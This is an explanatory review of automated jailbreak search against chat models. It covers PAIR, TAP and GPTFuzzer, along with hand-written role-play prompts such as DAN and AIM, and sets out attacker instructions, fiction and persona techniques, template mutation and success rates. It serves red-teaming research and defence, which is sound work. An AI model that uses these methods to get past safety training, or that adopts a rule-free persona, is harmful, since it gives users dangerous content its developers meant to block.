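# Automated jailbreak search and role-play: PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer

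## Hand-written role-play jailbreaks and the idea of automatic search

PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer automatically search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model, such as ChatGPT, to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers published all three methods in the last four months of 2023, and all three use a language model to write the prompts. Many of the resulting prompts put the harmful request inside a story or ask the model to answer as a character, much like prompts that people had already written by hand and shared online. This could be because stories and characters are weak points that any search will find, or because the designers built them into the search methods.

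### Why chat models refuse

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and some of that text is hateful or dangerous. Developers therefore train chat models further to decline requests for things like malware or help with violence. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked six models 390 forbidden questions without using a jailbreak. Dolly, an open model without RLHF, answered about 86% of them. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, answered about 41% and was least resistant in areas such as legal and financial advice.

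The extra training teaches a model both to follow the user's instructions and to decline some of them, and these two habits can conflict. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, explain jailbreaks through this conflict. A successful jailbreak gets the model to put the user's instructions ahead of the developer's rules.

Fictional framing and role-play are separate jailbreak techniques, though many prompts use both. Fictional framing presents the request as part of a story, thought experiment or hypothetical case, such as a scene in a thriller. Role-play tells the model to answer as a character or persona, such as a chatbot that has no rules.

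Researchers often group personas and imagined scenarios under one label. The "Role Play" category of Yu and colleagues covers both and accounts for 141 of the 448 hand-written prompts they collected. Another 218 prompts ask the model to imitate a different AI system. These also count as role-play under the definition above, but Yu and colleagues put them in a separate category. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the single heading "Fictional Roleplay / Worldbuilding" and reports that prompts of this type still worked in July 2025, although developers seemed to have made significant fixes. A count under such a heading cannot show whether stories or characters made the prompts effective.

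### The prompts people wrote by hand

The best-known hand-written jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", or DAN. The user tells ChatGPT to become a character called DAN and repeatedly insists that this character has no rules to follow. Most accounts date it to December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November. The earliest copy that Shen and colleagues found was posted on Reddit on 8 January 2023.

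The "AIM" persona ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian") followed in about March 2023. It combines a fictional story, in which Niccolò Machiavelli invents an amoral chatbot, with an instruction to role-play as that chatbot. AIM was the most successful of the 448 prompts that Yu and colleagues tested on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. To find out why, they altered parts of the prompt. Changing the characters' names made little difference, but removing either the statements that the persona is immoral or the ban on refusing cut the success rate by almost half. They ran this test only on requests for misinformation, but the results fit their observation that DAN's many variants often differ only in the character's name.

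AIM and DAN spread easily because they are templates, reusable texts with a gap for any request. People traded them on Reddit, Discord and dedicated websites. JailbreakChat let visitors vote on which templates worked, and FlowGPT hosted prompts of every kind. Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts posted on these and other sources between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The jailbreaks were mostly amateur work. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 79% did so once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. When the researchers mapped all the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks landed close to ordinary prompts for games and stories in which ChatGPT plays a character, so a filter that works on meaning would have trouble telling them apart.

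The templates worked very well against the models of early 2023. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest families, which on average got GPT-3.5 to answer 69% of the forbidden questions. Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, 71% of the prompts fell below a 10% success rate. But the most effective prompts still worked 48% of the time, and changing a tenth of their words raised that to 86%.

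### Why researchers wanted automation

In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) start from a similar case. A template that worked on an older version of GPT-3.5 failed on its successor, but it worked on both after they added some text at the beginning. If such small edits can revive a known template, a program can make them, and a developer who trains only against templates already in circulation will always lag behind attackers.

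They also complain that writing jailbreaks by hand takes deep expertise and a lot of time. The claim about expertise seems wrong, because when Yu and colleagues asked 92 people to write jailbreaks, even inexperienced participants succeeded. The argument about time is stronger, since every new model version needs testing against a long list of requests. People may also overlook whole kinds of weakness that they hope a program would find. Given that hope, it seems odd at first that automated searches produce more stories and characters.

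The first automatic method to work reliably on chat models produced nothing of the sort. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in July 2023. GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix of about 20 tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model reads text. It looks for a suffix that makes the model open its reply by agreeing, on the theory that a model which has begun to comply will carry on. If $x_{1:n}$ is the request with its suffix, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ is the agreeing opening, GCG minimises

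$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

by changing only the tokens of the suffix. Tokens are discrete, so the method cannot nudge them gradually. It uses the gradient of the loss to estimate, for each position, which 256 replacement tokens look most promising. From these it draws 512 single-token swaps at random, computes the true loss for each, keeps the best one and starts again, for 500 rounds.

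GCG succeeded for 99 of 100 harmful requests on Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, and for 56 on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI do not release. Zou and colleagues therefore optimised suffixes on open models and tried them on closed ones. At least one of several suffixes worked for 87% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 47% on GPT-4, but only 2% on Claude 2.

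The suffixes are gibberish to a human reader, which makes them easy to catch. A perplexity filter blocks text that is too improbable according to a language model. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) tried one on prompts aimed at Vicuna-13B. It cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 3%, but cut that of their own readable prompts only from 88% to 81%. On GPT-3.5, however, the same filter cut the success rate of their prompts from 51% to 17%.

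This left room for an automatic search that wrote readable prompts and was black-box, meaning it used only the replies of the target (the model under attack). Three such methods appeared within five months of GCG. GPTFuzzer, released in September 2023, alters human-written templates. PAIR, by Chao and colleagues, followed on 12 October and uses one language model to repeatedly rewrite a prompt based on the target's replies. In December, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into TAP, which tries several rewrites at each step and discards the weak ones.

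### How researchers measure success

In PAIR, the task is to find a prompt $P$ such that $\text{JUDGE}(P, R) = 1$, where $R$ is the target's reply. The judge is the model or classifier that decides whether a reply counts as a jailbreak. The success rate is the share of test requests for which the judge finds a jailbreak, so it depends on the requests, the number of attempts allowed, and the judge.

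Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, which includes 500 harmful instructions. Many are near-duplicates, so PAIR's designers picked a subset of 50, which TAP's designers also used. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) later assembled 100 distinct requests in ten categories, 55 of them new and the rest from AdvBench and other collections. It matches each with a harmless request on the same topic, to expose models that refuse too much. JailbreakBench came out after PAIR, so PAIR's results on it come from a July 2024 revision of the PAIR paper.

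Automated methods use very different numbers of queries, or prompts to the target model. In its main experiments, PAIR sends at most 90 for each request, while GCG sends roughly 256,000. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of success rates are invalid regardless of the statistics, because the two rates measure different things. They liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A method that counts the best of many tries has a similar advantage over one that gets a single try.

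The judge causes the most trouble. The crudest kind, used for GCG, checks the reply against a list of phrases. According to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), the attack counts as successful if the reply contains no apology or other stock refusal phrase. This test wrongly counts a rambling, useless answer as a success and misses a harmful answer that happens to include the word "illegal".

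Chao and colleagues compared six judges for PAIR on 100 pairs of prompts and replies, about half of them real jailbreaks. Three experts labelled each pair, agreeing about 95% of the time, and their majority vote was taken as the correct label. GPT-4 scored replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak.

| Judge | Agreement with human majority | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
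| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| GCG's phrase list | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| BERT (a small fine-tuned classifier) | 66% | 4% | 74% |
| Classifier from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Llama Guard (an open safety classifier) | 76% | 7% | 47% |

False positives are the share of harmless replies that the judge flags as jailbreaks, and misses are the share of jailbreaks it does not flag. If 50 out of 100 replies were jailbreaks, then at these error rates GPT-4 would flag about 55 replies and Llama Guard 30.

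PAIR's designers chose Llama Guard all the same, because anyone can run it and because they cared most about avoiding false positives. They say it has the lowest false-positive rate of the six judges, but in their own figures BERT's is lower and GPT-4-Turbo's is equal. Their priority still makes sense for a search. PAIR stops at the first reply the judge accepts, so a false positive ends the search early, and every further prompt is another chance of one. If the judge misses a successful jailbreak, a later prompt may still get through.

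The error rates also depend on the examples being judged. Chao and colleagues repeated the comparison for JailbreakBench on 300 examples, a third of which were harmless exchanges that superficially resembled harmful ones. GPT-4's agreement stayed high at 90%, but the phrase list's fell from 80% to 56%. Llama Guard missed 61% of jailbreaks.

Recent audits report worse results for judges. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested three general chat models as judges on 596 replies with human labels and found that they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four specialised judges on replies to five attacks, including PAIR, and found that their average accuracy was only slightly above chance. Its human labellers saw only replies that another judge had already flagged, so the figure leaves out easy refusals and describes hard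 cases, but those cases decide an attack's success rate.

The main results in the PAIR and TAP papers can't be compared directly because they were judged differently. Llama Guard judged PAIR's JailbreakBench results. Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge TAP's and also checked the replies by hand. They ran PAIR as a baseline too, and that experiment is a better basis for comparing the two searches.

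## PAIR and TAP: one language model rewrites prompts to attack another

PAIR stands for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, and TAP for Tree of Attacks with Pruning. PAIR automates the manual process of reading a chatbot's refusal, rewording the request and trying again. A language model called the attacker does the rewording.

### The PAIR loop

The search starts with a request that the target refuses and with the attacker instructions, the standing text that tells the attacker its task. Each turn has four steps:

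1. The attacker writes a prompt meant to make the target answer the request.
2. The target replies to that prompt alone, without seeing any earlier attempt.
3. The judge decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak.
4. If it does, the search stops. Otherwise the prompt, the reply and the verdict join the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker writes a new prompt.

Before each new prompt, the attacker also writes a few sentences about what went wrong and what to change. When Chao and colleagues removed these notes, the success rate on Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%.

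Suppose a developer has trained the target never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. The attacker writes its first prompt as a librarian who needs the ending for a catalogue, and the target refuses. The attacker writes that the direct question failed, then requests a story in which two book club members argue about the last chapter. The target writes the scene, but neither character names the murderer, so the judge again finds no jailbreak. The attacker writes that the story avoided a refusal but left out the answer, and in its third prompt it requests the same scene with a character who has to prove her theory. If the reply names the murderer, the search ends.

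Chao and colleagues call one run of this loop a stream. For each request, they run 30 streams in parallel and stop each after three turns, for a limit of 90 queries. They chose these numbers after running streams for up to 12 turns against Vicuna. Most successes came on the first or second turn, and each later turn added fewer. In streams of more than 50 turns, performance dropped because the attacker got stuck repeating itself.

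A new stream gives the attacker another chance at the productive early turns. Thirty streams of three turns contain 60 first and second turns, while three streams of 30 turns contain only six. Because the attacker's output is partly random, a new stream may open with a different idea, whereas a long one keeps building on ideas that have failed. PAIR's success therefore seems to come more from trying many openings than from refining prompts over many turns, and those openings depend heavily on the instructions given to the attacker.

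### The attacker instructions

The instructions present the job as safety testing. They state the request, give the words the target's reply should ideally start with, and explain the scoring and the output format. They also recommend ways to attack.

The original version, which Mehrotra and colleagues reused for TAP, recommends disguising sensitive words, setting up a role-play scenario and trying creative approaches that the target's training may not cover. It includes two example prompts. One puts the request inside a novel and adds emotional pressure to finish the book, with a note explaining that the scenario distances the request from reality. The other is a word game that replaces sensitive words with harmless ones. A sample of the attacker's notes also attributes a score of 6 out of 10 to a role-play scenario. Because the text supplies these examples, the attacker doesn't have to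 discover fiction or role-play on its own.

In the July 2024 version of PAIR, Chao and colleagues use three sets of instructions, each with its own examples. One recommends role-playing, another logical appeal (giving reasons why the target should answer), and the third authority endorsement (citing a trusted source). Different streams use different sets. PAIR's main results come from this version.

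### PAIR's results

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, with the open model Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker. They compared it with GCG, which adds gibberish suffixes to prompts, and with ten popular templates from JailbreakChat. GCG needs the target's weights, so they could run it only on the two open target models.

| Target | PAIR | GCG | Hand-written templates (average of ten) |
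|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | – | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | – | 3% |
| Claude-1 | 3% | – | 0% |
| Claude-2 | 0% | – | 0% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | – | 17% |

PAIR was far faster and cheaper than GCG. A successful search on Vicuna took an average of ten queries and about half a minute, and cost less than three cents, while GCG ran for nearly two hours on a high-end graphics processor. But GCG was more effective against Llama-2, where it succeeded on 54% of the 50 AdvBench requests, compared with only 10% for PAIR.

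The comparison with hand-written templates is less fair. PAIR got up to 90 tries per request, while each template got one, and the table gives the average over the ten templates. A person who tried all ten on each request would succeed at least as often as with the best single template. On the other hand, Chao and colleagues picked templates they knew worked well. The figures show that PAIR found many jailbreaks without human help, but not that its prompts were better than hand-written ones.

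The attacker did not need to be a strong model. PAIR succeeded for 78% of requests when Vicuna attacked another copy of itself, compared with 69% when the larger GPT-3.5 was the attacker. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's own safety training hindered it as an attacker. GPT-3.5 also made more formatting errors, which they could prevent in open models by writing the start of the attacker's output themselves.

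Many of PAIR's prompts also worked on models other than the one it had attacked. Of the prompts that succeeded on GPT-4, 71% worked on Vicuna, 65% on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini Pro, but no more than 2% on Llama-2 or either Claude model. Prompts found on Vicuna worked 27% of the time on GPT-4, compared with 4% for GCG's suffixes, although the suffixes did slightly better on GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues think readable prompts exploit weaknesses that models share because they were trained on similar data. If so, the failures on Llama-2 and Claude suggest that safety training can remove much of the shared weakness.

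### How TAP extends the search

Mehrotra and colleagues found two faults in PAIR. Its streams all begin with the same conversation history, so many of their opening prompts use nearly the same approach. Most of its prompts also drift off topic and no longer ask for the information in the original request. Once an off-topic prompt enters the history, the next prompt is more likely to be off topic too.

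TAP replaces the separate streams with a tree and adds two rounds of pruning. At each level, it does the following:

1. The attacker writes several new versions of every surviving prompt, using the history of that branch.
2. An evaluator model removes the off-topic prompts before the target sees them.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator, now acting as judge, scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
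4. If no reply scores 10, TAP keeps the highest-scoring prompts and discards the rest.

PAIR is the special case with one new version per prompt and no pruning. In their experiments, Mehrotra and colleagues used four branches per prompt, a width of ten surviving prompts and a depth of ten levels. The first level has 4 prompts, and all of them can survive. The second has 16, which TAP cuts to 10. From the third level on, the 10 survivors produce 40 prompts, and TAP again keeps 10. Level $i$ therefore has at most

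$$4 \cdot \min(4^{\,i-1},\, 10)$$

prompts, and ten levels have at most $4 + 16 + 8 \times 40 = 340$. Most searches end long before that, because TAP stops at the first success and never sends the off-topic prompts.

The instructions for the relevance check say that a prompt may contain a long and convoluted story, and that the evaluator should ignore the story and consider only what information the prompt requests. Without this rule, the evaluator might discard fictional prompts as off topic. The rule shows that the designers expected the attacker to write stories, though it doesn't favour fiction over other approaches.

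### TAP compared with PAIR

Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods on the 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. They then labelled the replies themselves without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Target | TAP / PAIR, GPT-4 as judge | TAP / PAIR, human judgement | Average queries, TAP / PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% / 94% | 84% / 82% | 12 / 15 |
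| Llama-2-7B | 4% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 66 / 60 |
| GPT-4 | 90% / 60% | 74% / 60% | 29 / 40 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% / 44% | 76% / 58% | 23 / 47 |
| GPT-4o | 94% / 78% | 88% / 62% | 16 / 40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% / 24% | 42% / 22% | 116 / 55 |

TAP had a higher success rate than PAIR on every target under both kinds of judgement. Most rates were lower with human labels, though PAIR's rate on GPT-4-Turbo was higher. TAP's lead was also roughly half as large with human labels, falling from 30 percentage points to 14 on GPT-4 and from 40 to 18 on GPT-4-Turbo.

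TAP's larger query limit may explain part of its remaining lead. PAIR averaged exactly 60 queries on Llama-2, where it never succeeded, which implies that 60 was its limit in this experiment. TAP could send several hundred. On the GPT models, TAP still used fewer queries than PAIR on average, so its searches were more efficient. But on Claude 3 Opus it averaged 116, almost twice PAIR's apparent limit, so some of its extra successes there could come from trying for longer.

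Mehrotra and colleagues also tested versions of TAP with parts removed, using GPT-4-Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they ran this version up to 40 times per request to make up for its fewer queries. Without the relevance check, the success rate was 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. This version still kept only the ten highest-scoring prompts at each level, so off-topic prompts could crowd out useful ones. The gap between 84% and 72% is only six of the 50 requests, so the reduction in queries is the clearer benefit of the check.

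The choice of evaluator mattered even more. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator lowered the success rate to about 4%, because GPT-3.5 repeatedly judged attacks successful too early, which ended the search.

TAP's prompts transferred to other models no more reliably than PAIR's. Of the 42 TAP prompts that succeeded on GPT-4-Turbo, 24 also worked on GPT-4 and 6 on Claude 3 Opus. For PAIR, 18 of 22 worked on GPT-4 and 7 on Claude 3 Opus. PAIR's share may be higher because it succeeds only on the easier requests, which many models will answer. The transfer rates for both methods are also on the high side, because Mehrotra and colleagues asked the judge about each prompt ten times and counted the prompt as a success if any verdict was positive.

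### Results on newer models

Developers have since replaced most of these target models, so the figures above describe older systems. PAIR and TAP remain common baselines for newer methods, but recent results for them vary widely.

Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *TRAP*, ran PAIR and TAP on all 520 AdvBench requests against seven models, most of them released in 2025. TAP's success rate was 25% on DeepSeek V3.2, 17% on GPT-4o mini, 7% on Qwen3-235B and 4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. PAIR's did not exceed 9% on any model. Neither method succeeded on any request against GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. Their own method learns which attack strategies work on a target, and it succeeded on 46% to 98% of requests against the other six models.

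Better safety training probably can't explain all of the decline. PAIR succeeded on only 5% of requests against Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, although it had done well against Vicuna, which is about as old. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh kept the baselines' original settings and did not give the methods equal numbers of queries. When they changed the judge, the ranking of the methods changed.

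Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, report very different results for TAP on GPT-OSS 120B. They used the 50 AdvBench requests from the original TAP experiments and tried five attackers:

| Attacker | TAP's success rate on GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 89% |
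| Kimi K2.5 | 94% |

GPT-OSS 120B also served as the judge in this experiment, and its verdicts agreed only fairly well with a human annotator's. The requests and the judge both differ from those of Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gap between these rates and zero. But changing only the attacker changed the rate by 53 percentage points. A low success rate for TAP may therefore reflect the choice of attacker more than the safety of the target.

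### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of this effect, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with PAIR, TAP and two other methods that use a language model as the attacker. The 29 targets included o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training, so that they wouldn't refuse, by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

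More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. If $a$ and $t$ are the MMLU-Pro scores of attacker and target, Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For a success rate $p$, their median trend across targets is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79.$$

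When the attacker and target have equal scores, $\delta$ is zero and the formula gives a success rate of about 31%. An attacker that scores 62% would succeed about 71% of the time against a target that scores 38%. With the scores reversed, the rate would be about 8%. A request counts as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and the rate for each attacker-target pair comes from the best of the four methods.

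Four early Llama models, including the Llama-2 models, are exceptions to this trend because they resisted attack much better than their test scores would predict. This fits PAIR's and TAP's failures on Llama-2, and shows that heavy safety training can protect even a weak model. The training also made Llama-2 sometimes refuse harmless requests.

An attacker's success correlated most strongly with its scores on social-science subjects such as psychology, and less strongly with its scores on science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers draw on an understanding of persuasion. The evidence is weak, because stronger models score higher on almost everything and a multiple-choice test does not measure persuasion directly.

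With equal numbers of queries, PAIR and TAP beat the two other methods overall, but the other two did better on the most resistant targets. Changing the judge inside PAIR made almost no difference to the best result of 25 attempts. This need not conflict with TAP's sharp drop in performance under a poor evaluator, because Panfilov and colleagues scored every reply afterwards with a separate judge, so one false positive could not ruin the whole search.

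### How useful the answers are

A reply can count as a jailbreak and still be wrong. Correctness is hard to check for harmful requests, because few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and testing them would be dangerous. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, then using jailbreaks to get answers and checking whether those were correct.

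They define the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses under a jailbreak:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy under the jailbreak}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

The accuracy under the jailbreak covers only questions that the model actually answers, so refusals do not add to the tax.

In one experiment, researchers instructed Llama 3.1 70B to refuse maths questions. The model normally solved 94% of a set of primary-school word problems. Under PAIR the tax reached 91%, so only about 8% of its answers were correct. Simply countermanding the refusal instruction restored the answers with no loss of accuracy, so the instruction itself did not cause the drop. The tax was similarly high for most attacks on the larger Llama 3.1 405B.

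The rewriting is probably the cause, because PAIR's attacker can drop or change details of the question while it builds a new context around it. Nikolić and colleagues told TAP's attacker to keep the core information unchanged, but the model still lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems.

The tax was smaller when they relied on a model's own safety training. They reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs and drug trafficking, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. PAIR and TAP both got answers in more than 99% of cases, and no attack tested had a tax above 26%. Testing on maths may also exaggerate the problem, because changing one number ruins the answer, while a request for a phishing email can keep its meaning after heavy rewording.

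## GPTFuzzer: changing templates that people wrote

GPTFuzzer searches for templates that can each work for many requests, whereas PAIR and TAP write a new prompt for every request. It starts from templates that people had already shared online.

### From software testing to language models

The method comes from fuzzing, a way of testing software that dates from 1990. A fuzzer feeds a program many random or slightly altered inputs to see which ones make it crash. GPTFuzzer follows AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a popular fuzzer that starts from a pool of sample inputs called seeds. AFL picks a seed, changes it and runs the program on the result. If the new input crashes the program or reaches code that no earlier input had reached, AFL adds it to the pool and can change it further in later rounds.

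GPTFuzzer's designers, Yu and colleagues, used 77 hand-written jailbreak templates as seeds. Each round has five steps:

1. GPTFuzzer picks a template from the pool.
2. A language model, ChatGPT in their experiments, changes the template.
3. GPTFuzzer inserts a request into the gap.
4. The target replies to the resulting prompt.
5. If the judge finds a jailbreak, the new template joins the pool. Otherwise GPTFuzzer discards it.

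Software fuzzers usually alter raw data at random, which would turn a readable template into nonsense. The language model instead makes one of five changes:

- **Generate** writes a new template in the same style with a different story or scenario.
- **Crossover** merges two templates into one.
- **Expand** adds new sentences at the beginning.
- **Shorten** condenses long sentences.
- **Rephrase** rewords every sentence but keeps the meaning.

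In one example, the seed is a scene in which a villain explains his plan to a captured hero. Generate kept the trick but changed the characters and the setting, producing a scene in which a sorceress in a castle explains her plan.

The search sends tens of thousands of queries, so it needs a fast judge. Yu and colleagues paired the 77 templates with 100 requests, labelled ChatGPT's 7,700 replies by hand, and trained a small classifier called RoBERTa on 80% of them. On the remaining 1,540 replies, RoBERTa was right 96% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4 and 71% for a list of refusal phrases. It took 37 seconds, while GPT-4 took almost an hour and a half. The test replies answered new requests but came from the same model and templates as the training data, so the judge may be less accurate on another model's replies to new templates.

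### Choosing which template to change

Some templates work far better than others, so picking seeds at random wastes queries. But a search that always picks the current best may never find a better one. A standard compromise, called UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each seed a score and picks the highest:

$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the seed's average reward, which measures how well the templates made from it have worked, from 0 to 1. $N$ is the number of rounds so far, and $n$ is the number of times the search has picked this seed. The second term is a bonus for seeds the search has rarely picked, and the constant $c$ sets its weight.

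Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and 100 rounds have passed. Seed A has been picked 40 times with an average reward of 0.6, so it scores 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84. Seed B has been picked only four times and averages 0.2, but its larger bonus raises its score to 0.2 + 0.68 = 0.88, so GPTFuzzer picks B next. If B's new template fails, B's average drops to 0.16 and its score to 0.78, which puts A ahead again.

UCB can still select mostly from one family of templates. If a seed succeeds early, UCB selects it more often, and its successful offspring join the pool. Each new template has $n = 0$, so it gets the largest possible bonus, about 1.5 in this example. Since most new templates descend from that early seed, UCB mostly selects from its family and may rarely try seeds with more potential.

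Yu and colleagues therefore arrange the templates in a tree and search it with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search that they call MCTS-Explore. The original seeds are children of the root, and each new template is a child of the one it was made from. In every round, the search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score. Ordinary tree search continues until it reaches a template with no children, so it never reuses a good template that already has some. MCTS-Explore can stop at each step, with probability $p$, and use the template it has reached.

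It also reduces the reward for success in long lineages. If a new template earns a reward $r$ and the path to its parent contains $L$ nodes, including the root, every node on that path is credited with

$$\max(r - \alpha L,\ \beta).$$

A year later, the same team published a revised version of the method in *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which sets $\alpha$ to 0.1, $\beta$ to 0.2 and $p$ to 0.1. With these values, a template that works for 90% of requests gets a reward of 0.7 if its parent is an original seed, but the minimum of 0.2 if its parent is six generations further down. A walk towards a template at that depth has a 53% chance of getting there without stopping early.

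### Results on Llama-2

Yu and colleagues first tried the 77 human templates unchanged on 100 requests.

| Target | Best single template | Five best together | Templates that worked per request (average) | Templates that never worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99% | 100% | 57 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 99% | 100% | 22 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% | 47% | 1 | 47 |

ChatGPT and Vicuna left almost no room for improvement, so the main experiments targeted Llama-2. In the first, GPTFuzzer had up to 500 queries for each of the 46 requests that had resisted every human template. In the second, it looked for templates that work on many requests, testing each new template on all 100. The limit of 50,000 queries allowed about 500 new templates. Yu and colleagues repeated both experiments with different sets of seeds:

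| Seeds | Resistant requests broken (of 46) | Average queries | Best new template, all 100 requests | Five best together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The five best | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

Good seeds made the search for a single request much faster. They mattered less in the longer search, where seeds that had never worked led to a better top template than seeds that had worked before. Differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

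The success of the failed seeds is the more surprising result. Yu and colleagues suggest that these templates contain sound techniques that were too weak on their own, or that Llama-2's developers had trained it to refuse them specifically. If the second explanation is right, the model learned to refuse particular texts but not the idea behind them. The larger number of attempts also helped, since GPTFuzzer tried up to 500 new prompts on each resistant request, compared with one try for each of the 77 human templates before.

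Choosing the best of 500 templates by their results on the requests used to find them also favours templates that succeeded by chance. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment. They ran the search on ChatGPT, Llama-2 and Vicuna at once, keeping only templates that worked on all three, and tried the five best on 100 new requests. At least one of the five succeeded for every request on ChatGPT, for more than 90% on Claude 2 and for more than 60% on GPT-4.

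PAIR never succeeded on Claude 2, but its result is not comparable with GPTFuzzer's because the judges were different and some of GPTFuzzer's requests were mild, such as how to make someone step in poo.

### Which parts of the search matter

Yu and colleagues also repeated the 50,000-query search on Llama-2 with either a different method for choosing seeds or only one of the five changes allowed.

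| Version | Best template | Five best together |
|---|---|---|
| Full GPTFuzzer | 60% | 87% |
| Seeds chosen by UCB | 55% | 81% |
| Seeds chosen at random | 37% | 55% |
| Seeds chosen in turn | 29% | 59% |
| Crossover only | 47% | 72% |
| Expand only | 39% | 65% |
| Generate only | 37% | 55% |
| Rephrase only | 32% | 59% |
| Shorten only | 23% | 49% |

Favouring successful seeds clearly helps, but MCTS-Explore is only slightly better than UCB. In LLM-Fuzzer, which averages each figure over five runs, the gap was four percentage points, and the full method's results varied by about three points.

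The five changes seem to overlap. Any one alone did much worse than all five together, but removing one at a time in LLM-Fuzzer lowered the best template's success rate by only two to six percentage points. Crossover and expand, the strongest on their own, both tend to make templates longer, and Yu and colleagues suspect that safety-trained models are weaker against long templates. Generate, the only change meant to invent a new scenario, did no better than expand.

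### What the search can discover

Yu and colleagues concede that GPTFuzzer's templates "often share analogous expressions or structures" and that it has difficulty finding new kinds of attack. The design makes this likely because GPTFuzzer keeps a template only if it succeeds, whereas AFL rewards novelty directly by keeping inputs that reach new code. MCTS-Explore spreads the search over more families of templates, but each family still starts from a template that a person wrote.

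Nearly all of those templates use role-play. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) collected 78 templates from JailbreakChat for *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, and Yu and colleagues used 77 of them as seeds. Liu, Deng and colleagues put 76 of the 78 under "pretending", a broad heading for prompts that change the context of the conversation but still ask for the same answer. The narrower label "character role play", for prompts that make ChatGPT adopt a persona, covers 70 of the 78, judging by the number of test runs they report. At least 69 of the 77 seeds, or about 90%, therefore use a persona.

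The share of prompts that use fiction is less certain, because Liu and colleagues have no category for it. Yu and colleagues write that the scenario in a template is typically a detailed story, a conversation or a description of a scene. Only two of the 78 prompts involve no pretending. One asks for the output of a computer program, and the other tells the model to enter a developer mode.

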